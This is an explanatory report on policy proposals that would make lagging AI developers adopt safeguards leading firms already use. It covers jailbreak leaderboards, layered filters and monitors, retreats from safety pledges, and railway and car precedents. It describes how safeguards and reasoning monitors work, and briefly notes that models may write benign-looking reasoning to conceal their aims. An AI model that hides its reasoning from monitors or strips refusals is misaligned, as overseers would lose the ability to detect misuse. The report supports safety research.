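# Requiring lagging AI developers to adopt safeguards that leading developers already use

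## What it means to require safeguards that others already use

Developers of advanced AI models use safeguards, which are technical measures and working practices meant to stop a model from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. Some developers use many more of them than others, even where the methods are public. One proposal for closing this gap is a law requiring every developer to adopt safeguards that some already use.

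Safeguards can differ widely even between models released within a day of each other. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). OpenAI had set the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol for 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, then ran the same attacks against both models, and against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see which would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

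FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how well four models resisted jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but they found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the other two models. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and in its judgement other developers publicly describe the matching defences and run them in their products. The good results are provisional because they cover only the attacks FAR.AI ran, and it expects a skilled attacker to do better than its automated toolkit.

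In this report, a leader is a developer whose safeguards are among the strongest in use, and a laggard is one that lacks safeguards its peers use. By these definitions, OpenAI was a leader in July 2026 and SpaceXAI was a laggard. Neither term refers to how capable a developer's models are.

### Diffusion mandates and other kinds of rule

A diffusion mandate is a rule that requires all firms to adopt a safety measure that some already use. The US imposed such rules for railway brakes and, more than a century later, for stability control in cars.

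A technology-forcing rule requires a level of safety that no firm has yet reached, so someone must invent a way to reach it. With the American air pollution rules of the 1970s, for example, regulators wanted to force carmakers to develop new devices for controlling exhaust, but did not specify what the devices should be or how they should work (Equitable Growth, 2016). An AI law that required models to resist every jailbreak would also be technology-forcing, since FAR.AI holds that every frontier model, even the strongest, can be broken with enough resources.

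A regulator drafting a diffusion mandate can look at the leading developers to see whether a safeguard is feasible, roughly what it costs and how well customers tolerate it, whereas a technology-forcing rule is a bet that someone will invent what it requires. The diffusion mandate is less risky but also less ambitious, because it can bring laggards up to the leaders' level without improving the leaders themselves.

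Three other instruments are easy to confuse with a diffusion mandate: bans, disclosure duties and voluntary pledges. A ban stops an activity altogether, as a law against publishing the weights of any model above some level of capability would. A diffusion mandate lets the laggard keep selling its model if it installs the safeguard. A disclosure duty requires a firm to report what it does, and a firm can satisfy a pure disclosure duty by truthfully reporting that its safeguards are thin. California's SB 53 is largely of this type. It requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks and report incidents, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency, a way to build up evidence for later regulation. A voluntary pledge may contain the same measures as a mandate, but firms can decline to sign it. Several leading American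 developers made such pledges at the White House in 2023.

A diffusion mandate can also be loosely or tightly worded. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as one that makes developers test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still nascent. If they are not, a more rules-heavy approach may be better. A mandate that names a particular safeguard therefore assumes that at least this safeguard is mature.

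### One harmful request in a layered system

Most of these safeguards apply at different stages of handling a single request. Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help producing a dangerous pathogen.

The earliest safeguard, refusal training, is applied before the model reaches users. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests that it should decline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its report on frontier safeguards that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities intact. A jailbreak can therefore still bring out the knowledge. Developers who respond by training the model to be more cautious run into over-refusal, where it declines harmless requests such as ordinary medical questions.

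For this reason many developers add filters, separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. The input filter checks the user's message, often with a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to break the developer's rules. The system blocks the message if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more innocent ones. Google and Meta have both published families of such classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, so other developers don't have to build a filter from scratch.

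If the pathogen request passes the input filter, the model starts to work on it, and monitors can then look for signs of harm. A monitor is any system that checks a model's reasoning, internal signals, actions or users for such signs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor that reads it may detect a harmful purpose before it reaches the answer. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a promising research direction but cautions that models may learn to write reasoning that looks benign while concealing what they are doing. Other monitors, called probes, don't use the written reasoning but the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Probes take little compute to run, though developers generally have to retrain them for every new model.

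An output filter then screens the answer. It can do this while the model is still producing the text, so the system can cut off a dangerous reply partway through.

The developer can also review the account behind a request, whether or not it blocks that request. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people examine some of the flagged cases. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for instance, authorised employees assess content when the automatic classification is too uncertain. Stored logs let a developer find patterns that the real-time filters missed. The developer can escalate from blocking an answer to closing the session and, in severe cases, reporting the user to the police. Human review is slow and hard to scale, and it exposes users' conversations to strangers. Some developers also give verified users, such as medical researchers, a version with fewer restrictions.

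SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested these layers separately in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. One benchmark measured whether the model would help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. A version without any biological safeguards refused none of the requests and scored 69.8% on the task, which showed that the model had the capability. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early version had only its biological filters switched off, so refusals depended on its training. It refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the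 filters.

A customer would not have noticed any of this, because the filters in the finished product made up for the missing refusals. SecureBio still considered the gap important, since a jailbreak may defeat the filters and a developer may turn them off for trusted users. This was one benchmark on one model, but it shows a difficulty in drafting a requirement. The early version would have passed if the rule tested only whether the finished product refuses. Requiring each layer separately would have caught the gap, but it would also have fixed in law how a developer must build its system.

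### Testing, frameworks and published weights

SecureBio's work for OpenAI was close to red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find weaknesses. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November, and the public release followed on 17 November. Members of the public can also do red-teaming. Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays them to attack anonymized models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in its November 2026 contest and made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the unevenness that FAR.AI found in July persisted in November.

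A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual procedure in two steps. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, for example whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two firms can both follow this procedure and end up with very different safeguards, because each sets its own thresholds and decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

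The walkthrough above assumed a closed model, which users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download and adaptation. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it. Filters, reasoning monitors and account review are separate from the weights, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model or to withdraw it.

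Even the refusals may not last, because fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove behaviour as well as add it. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum reports that harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training with few examples, sometimes only dozens.

### Capable models with weak safeguards

A developer can be near the front in capability and well behind in safeguards, though some of the firms with the best models also have the best safeguards. Constellation Research judged Grok 4.5 to be on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the same month that FAR.AI found Grok the easiest of four models to break. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a few months behind the best American models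 in capability and much further behind in safety. A comparison across many model families, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that reasoning models were far more capable than models without reasoning but had about the same safety scores.

A diffusion mandate matters most for firms with strong models and poor safeguards. Their models can give attackers a lot of dangerous help, while a weak model can give little even with no safeguards. They also make other firms' precautions less effective because, as FAR.AI notes, an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another.

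A lagging firm can catch up. A later model from the same company, Grok 4.7, ranked third in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's index of how well models withstand common attacks, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. F5 and FAR.AI use different tests, so comparing their results would not show how much Grok improved. Still, the results make it unwise to base a law on a list of today's worst performers.

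### What the case for a mandate depends on

Requiring lagging developers to adopt a safeguard makes sense only if three conditions hold. The first is that the safeguard works, meaning that it prevents serious misuse when an ordinary firm adopts it, without making models refuse an intolerable number of legitimate requests.

Someone also has to be able to check that a firm has adopted the safeguard properly, since a filter that exists only on paper or catches very little would satisfy a carelessly written rule. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models.

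The rule also has to be enforceable against the firms that lag. Some are based outside the country that makes the rule, and some publish their model weights, after which they no longer control the copies other people run.

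## Why some developers lag, and what a requirement changes

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, and the French company Mistral scored lowest with 0.33.

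| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | No |
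| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The table shows two of the six domains. The grading scales described absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

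These scores are only a rough guide to safeguards. Many of the indicators measure other things, such as military contracts or lobbying. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify it, so a company that does not disclose a good safeguard looks much like one that lacks it. Four of the five lowest scorers did not answer the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can build in their own controls.

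Anthropic and OpenAI did better than xAI (also called SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok, in both the index and FAR.AI's July tests. But Google DeepMind came third in the index, close behind OpenAI, even though FAR.AI could reliably jailbreak its Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a company with respectable policies can still sell a model that is fairly easy to jailbreak.

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so no single country's laws or business culture can explain why developers lag. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety frameworks, but the Chinese grades need careful interpretation. Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies work under binding state rules, including security assessments before release, and have less reason to make voluntary promises.

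### Why a firm leaves out a known safeguard

A safeguard such as a filter uses computing power on every request, needs specialists to build and test it, and may delay a release until they finish. In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against the theft of its models and their misuse for chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs". But Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the Anthropic employee who led the policy's latest rewrite stresses how much effort these protections took. Costs that are reasonable for Anthropic may also be high for a smaller company.

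Delay may be the hardest burden for developers to accept. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons, and says that such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they end. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that measure whether a model makes people better at causing harm. None of the nine companies in the index ran them on the flagship models the reviewers assessed.

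Developers would have more reason to pay for safeguards if they suffered the harm themselves, but much of it falls on outsiders. The index's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of others, including minors. The people in those images had no say in xAI's choice of safeguards. Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm, and the reviewers also mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Lawsuits work less well when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damages would exceed the company's assets.

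Customers can rarely see a developer's safeguards, or gaps like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't easily reward careful developers. Some of the index's reviewers worried about "safety-washing", where companies advertise their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Even a well-informed customer gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and is most likely to notice the filter when it blocks an innocent request.

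Customers notice and pay for capability, so a developer that is behind in coding or mathematics has a strong commercial reason to catch up. It has much less reason to copy a rival's safeguards as quickly. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can make catching up cheaper. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's skills, but its developer does not receive the filters, monitors and account checks that surround the original. Some refusals may carry over if they are in the training data, though a developer that wants useful answers has reason to remove them.

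Officials and people in the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington sees this as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation also happens outside China. Future of Life Institute cites an MIT Technology Review report that Elon Musk admitted xAI distils OpenAI's models. Even if the official is right, a firm that gets a strong model cheaply through distillation still chooses whether to add safeguards whose methods are public.

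### An example with two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how these causes work together. Two firms sell similar models, and safeguards would cost each firm 10. If neither adopts them, misuse causes total harm of 100. If only one adopts them, most misusers switch to the other firm and harm falls only to 90. If both adopt them, harm falls to 10. Each firm bears 5% of the total harm through lawsuits and lost reputation, and outsiders bear the rest.

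| Cost to Firm A | Firm B adopts | Firm B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A adopts | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 |
| Firm A does not adopt | 4.5 | 5 |

Firm A does better without safeguards whatever Firm B does. Skipping them saves Firm A 6 if Firm B has adopted them and 9.5 if Firm B has not. Firm B faces the same choice, so neither adopts them.

The result is bad for everyone else. Joint adoption would cost the two firms 20 and prevent 90 of harm, a net gain of 70. Adoption by only one firm would cost 10 and prevent 10 of harm, for no net gain.

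The firms also have no reason to agree to adopt safeguards. Each pays 5 when neither adopts them and 10.5 when both do, so they are better off leaving the harm to outsiders. If each firm's share of the harm rises to 20%, each is willing to adopt safeguards if it is confident that the other will. A firm whose rival has adopted them then pays 12 if it does the same and 18 if it does not. If its rival has not adopted them, it pays 28 with safeguards and 20 without.

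A law can change a firm's choice by penalising it for not adopting the safeguards. With the original share of 5%, a penalty above 9.5 makes adoption cheaper whatever the other firm does. A penalty between 6 and 9.5 works only on a firm that expects its rival to comply. These are expected penalties, so if inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine has to be above 19 to match the 9.5 threshold.

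A mandate on these two firms would prevent much less harm if misusers could switch to a third firm abroad or to a downloaded model.

### The race to the top

Either firm in the example would adopt safeguards without a law if doing so brought in more than 9.5 of extra business. Supporters of a "race to the top" in AI safety hope for rewards of this kind. Business customers want models they can rely on, a scandal can damage a brand, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer a careful employer. Once one company shows that a safeguard is affordable, its rivals also find it harder to justify not using it.

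Anthropic had this in mind when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, although *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates Google DeepMind's to May 2024. Anthropic also says some companies have introduced classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted comparable frameworks, and note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

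In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a release to do so.

Public rankings may add some pressure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said that more than half of the companies answered the latest survey, though there was little interest at first.

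Steven Adler argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that competitive pressure is useful but not enough. Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler*. He accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and a fix at one company puts pressure on the others. But this does not solve what he calls the adoption problem, getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, and Adler concludes that the race, if there is one, is slow. He wants minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". He acknowledges that Anthropic, as far as he knows, never claimed the race would be sufficient.

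Meta's delay is more striking because a framework is a document, which takes much less work to copy than a filter or a testing programme. By June 2026, nearly three years after Anthropic's first version, four of the nine companies in the index still had no framework of their own. Customers are also best at punishing faults they encounter themselves. They quickly notice a chatbot that flatters them, but very few will find out whether it would help someone else produce a pathogen.

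Some developers have improved. Meta, for example, rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between December 2025 and July 2026. Such gains are hard to credit to competition alone, since companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### Leaders' retreat from their own pledges

The leading developers have also loosened some of their promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the policies' shared features, commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate protections. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger thresholds.

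Anthropic's change drew the most attention. In February 2026, it stopped describing its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this has not happened yet. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

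Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote already let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. They also think the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Their main worry about other firms is that those firms will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

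The other three companies changed their policies in different ways:

- **OpenAI** gave itself room to respond to competitors in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
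- **Meta** wrote in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* that "we will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The corresponding sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its 2026 replacement, refers to a table of measures instead. The new version is stricter in another respect, because a model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophic threat, whereas before it had to enable the threat uniquely.
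- **Google DeepMind** had promised less to begin with. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* said only that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. The index's reviewers consider even this commitment void in practice.

Promises that depend on competitors fit the version of the example in which each firm bears 20% of the harm and adopts safeguards only if it expects the other to. A mandate could give firms that confidence. But besides competition, Anthropic blames the retreat on an anti-regulatory political climate and inconclusive tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that some of the protections it once envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A law requiring more developers to adopt existing safeguards would do little about these other problems.

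The retreat mostly concerns what companies would do about more dangerous future models. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, so lawmakers can still require other developers to adopt them. A mandate would also stop the leaders from dropping these protections if competition became fiercer.

### Do leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

Critics suspect that large AI companies support safety rules to burden their competitors. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for regulations that would lock out smaller firms.

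The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals have to charge higher prices or sell less, and the firm can then raise its own prices or win their customers. Fixed costs make this easier. A $10 million testing programme would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million. On this theory, a requirement to adopt the leaders' safeguards deserves particular suspicion, because the leaders already pay for them and most of the new cost falls on the laggards.

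If this motive dominated, leaders would generally support safety laws and laggards would oppose them. The lobbying positions that the Future of Life Institute collected do not follow this pattern closely. The main state bills were California's SB 1047, which would have set safety requirements for large models but failed in 2024; its more modest successor, SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. Companies also took sides on preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws.

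| Developer | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53, SB 315 and, cautiously, SB 1047 | Preemption, in 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 315 and preemption | SB 1047 and strict EU duties for general-purpose models |
| Google DeepMind | Federal leadership on AI rules | SB 1047; industry groups linked to Google opposed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Meta | Preemption | SB 1047 and strict EU duties; industry groups linked to Meta opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
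| xAI | SB 1047, through a post by Elon Musk | No public position on the others |

Anthropic is the only one of the top three that has mostly supported these laws. It also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Google were just as well placed to gain from burdens on weaker rivals, but they opposed several of the bills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against "burdensome regulation". OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Musk backed SB 1047 while running a company that now has one of the lowest scores in the index.

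Anthropic's support is consistent with both self-interest and real concern about AI, and its lobbying record cannot show which matters more. These bills also deal largely with disclosure, testing and audits, so companies might take other positions on a law that required particular safeguards. But a law's effects do not depend on its supporters' motives. In the two-firm example, a mandate would produce the same net gain of 70 whoever had lobbied for it.

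Lawmakers can answer part of the objection by exempting small companies, as California largely did in SB 53. Anthropic recommends in a footnote that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Such an exemption would not cover the largest laggards, Meta and Alibaba, which are among the world's biggest technology companies.

Exemptions based on size have gaps. A small developer may be able to produce a dangerous model as training becomes cheaper. A rule can also favour one kind of business over another, whatever their size. If a law required every developer to run filters on its own servers, a closed developer could comply fairly easily, but an open-weight developer would have to change how it distributes its models. A size threshold does not address this part of Mistral's complaint.

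### Whether a floor discourages leaders from going further

A legal minimum could also discourage leading developers from exceeding it. If customers and courts treat compliance as good enough, a company gets less credit for doing more, and its managers may find it harder to justify the expense.

The leading developers' policies suggest that they intend to do more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says the company will keep its separate Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents. But both companies have already revised earlier promises, so these statements of intent are weak evidence of what they will do when the extra safeguards become expensive.

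A requirement could also encourage leading developers to do more. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models if necessary. A requirement that brought lagging developers closer to that standard would make this condition easier to meet. Requiring only today's safeguards would probably not be enough to meet it, because Anthropic defines highly capable models as those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

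In the two-firm example, firms have about as little incentive to go further under a mandate as they had before it. Once both have adopted the safeguard, the remaining harm is 10 and each firm bears only 0.5 of it, so neither would spend much to remove it. Without a mandate, a firm that adopted the safeguard alone would also reduce its own share of the harm by just 0.5.

The effect on leading developers would depend largely on how the regulator updates the minimum requirements. If it adds each new safeguard that a leader introduces, the leader can no longer drop that safeguard later, which is a reason to be cautious about introducing it. But rivals then have to pay for the safeguard too, so using it no longer puts the leader at a disadvantage.

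## What similar rules did for railways and cars

### Railway brakes and couplers

In the early 1890s, workers still coupled the cars and set the brakes on most American freight trains by hand. To couple two cars, a man stood between them, guided a metal link into place and dropped in a pin to hold it. To stop the train, brakemen climbed along the tops of the moving cars and tightened the brakes one by one. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the US railway regulator, reports that in 1893 accidents injured one in nine trainmen and killed one in 115. Coupling caused 44% of the casualties.

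Two devices could remove most of this danger. An automatic coupler locks when two cars push together, and a worker can release it without stepping between them. An air brake lets the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains that compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. When the engineer lets air out of the pipe, the drop in pressure causes a valve on each car to send stored air into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. If the train breaks in two, the air escapes and the brakes come on automatically.

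By 1889 the railways had fitted automatic air brakes to 95% of their passenger cars but to less than 8% of their freight cars. Usselman attributes much of the difference to companies exchanging freight cars. A company's freight cars travelled all over the country in trains with other companies' cars, and any car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on the cars behind it. A company that paid for brakes on its own cars therefore gained little until the others did the same. Its position was like that of the firms in the earlier example that each bear 20% of the harm.

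Common ownership helped some western railways adopt air brakes early by making it easier for them to act together. According to notes published by Stanford University, 75% to 80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

The air brake also wasn't ready for long freight trains until the late 1880s. The Master Car Builders' Association, which set technical standards for the industry, tested brakes in the Burlington trials of 1886 and 1887. Air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which jolted the train violently. George Westinghouse, the brake's inventor, fixed this in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new valve. According to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, the association also adopted a standard outline for couplers so that those from different makers would fit together. Most railways installed the equipment on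 their freight trains only after the industry had found ways to coordinate such decisions.

According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, railways began installing the new equipment after 1888, partly because it raised productivity. Federal accident statistics, first published in 1889 and 1890, added to the pressure by showing how dangerous the old methods were. So by the time Congress acted, the industry had a tested device, a common standard and some willing adopters.

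### What the Safety Appliance Act required

Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893 to promote the safety of railway workers and travelers, and gave companies almost five years to comply. From January 1898, every train in interstate traffic needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without the hand brakes. Every car needed couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The Act did not specify a manufacturer or a design. It let the railways' association choose a standard height for the bars that connect freight cars, and required the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, to choose one if the association did not.

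The Act set a $100 fine for each violation and also gave workers and other railways reasons to enforce it. Courts had often denied compensation to injured workers on the ground that they had accepted the risks of the job. Under the Act, a worker hurt by unlawful equipment had not accepted the risk merely by staying in the job. A railway with enough braked cars of its own could also refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible brakes, so a railway that was slow to fit them risked losing traffic. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment.

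The ICC used its power under the Act to extend the deadline to August 1900, after many railways said that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to buy the equipment. Later rules were stricter. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, a second Act in 1903 required power brakes on at least 50% of the cars in a train and let the ICC raise the figure. The ICC raised it to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

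McDonald reproduces yearly figures for accidents in coupling and uncoupling cars. The last column below divides the injuries by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 11 |
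| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

The Act does not explain all of this improvement. The largest fall in deaths came between 1893 and 1894, four years before the original deadline, and the railways cut their workforce by a tenth over the same period. But the injury rate hardly changed from 1897 to 1899 and then fell by more than half in the two years around the final deadline, as one would expect if the law forced the last companies to comply. Better reporting of accidents may have hidden some of the improvement.

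A comparison with Britain, where the Act did not apply, also suggests that the Act reduced deaths from coupling. According to Aldrich, the American death rate from coupling fell by 55% between 1889 and 1901, from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen, while the British rate fell by 21%, from 0.94 to 0.74. American trainmen still had a dangerous job, since their death rate from all causes fell by only 14%. Congress later passed many more rules for locomotives and freight cars, but Aldrich thinks these achieved little because they dealt with minor risks.

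### From forcing technology to spreading it

American car regulation started with more ambitious aims. In 1966, Congress created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and gave it the power to require safety features that carmakers had no plans to develop. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) how the agency largely gave up requiring such features.

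In 1970 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that trucks and other heavy vehicles would have to stop from 60 miles per hour within 216 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, which were common on aircraft but not on road vehicles. NHTSA weakened the rule several times, but manufacturers sued anyway. In 1978 a federal court told the agency to produce better evidence from vehicles in use before it enforced the requirement. American manufacturers then had little reason to make the brakes needed to gather that evidence. One maker's output dropped from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984.

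The evidence eventually came from abroad. By 1991 Europe had 1.5 million antilock units in use and Australia had 900,000. In 1995 NHTSA issued a new rule that in effect required the antilock technology already mandatory in Europe. A 2009 rule brought stopping distances close to those in the original proposal, almost 40 years late.

After losses like this one, NHTSA issued few important new standards between about 1987 and 2002 and relied mainly on recalls of defective cars. When Congress pushed it to make rules again, it chose less risky ones. It adopted eight major safety rules between 2003 and 2013, and Mashaw and Harfst find that all eight largely required technology that manufacturers already used, planned to use or could easily adopt.

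### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels automatically when a car starts to skid. By NHTSA's estimates, the rule requiring it was the most valuable of the eight. NHTSA estimated from crash data that the system prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, 2007).

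A US rule issued in April 2007 required all new light vehicles to have electronic stability control by September 2011, with a little more time for some specialist manufacturers. Manufacturers had installed it in about 29% of light vehicles of model year 2006 and planned to reach 71% by 2011. About 98% of existing systems already met the rule's technical requirements. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports an estimated cost of $985 million a year, or an average of $58 per new vehicle.

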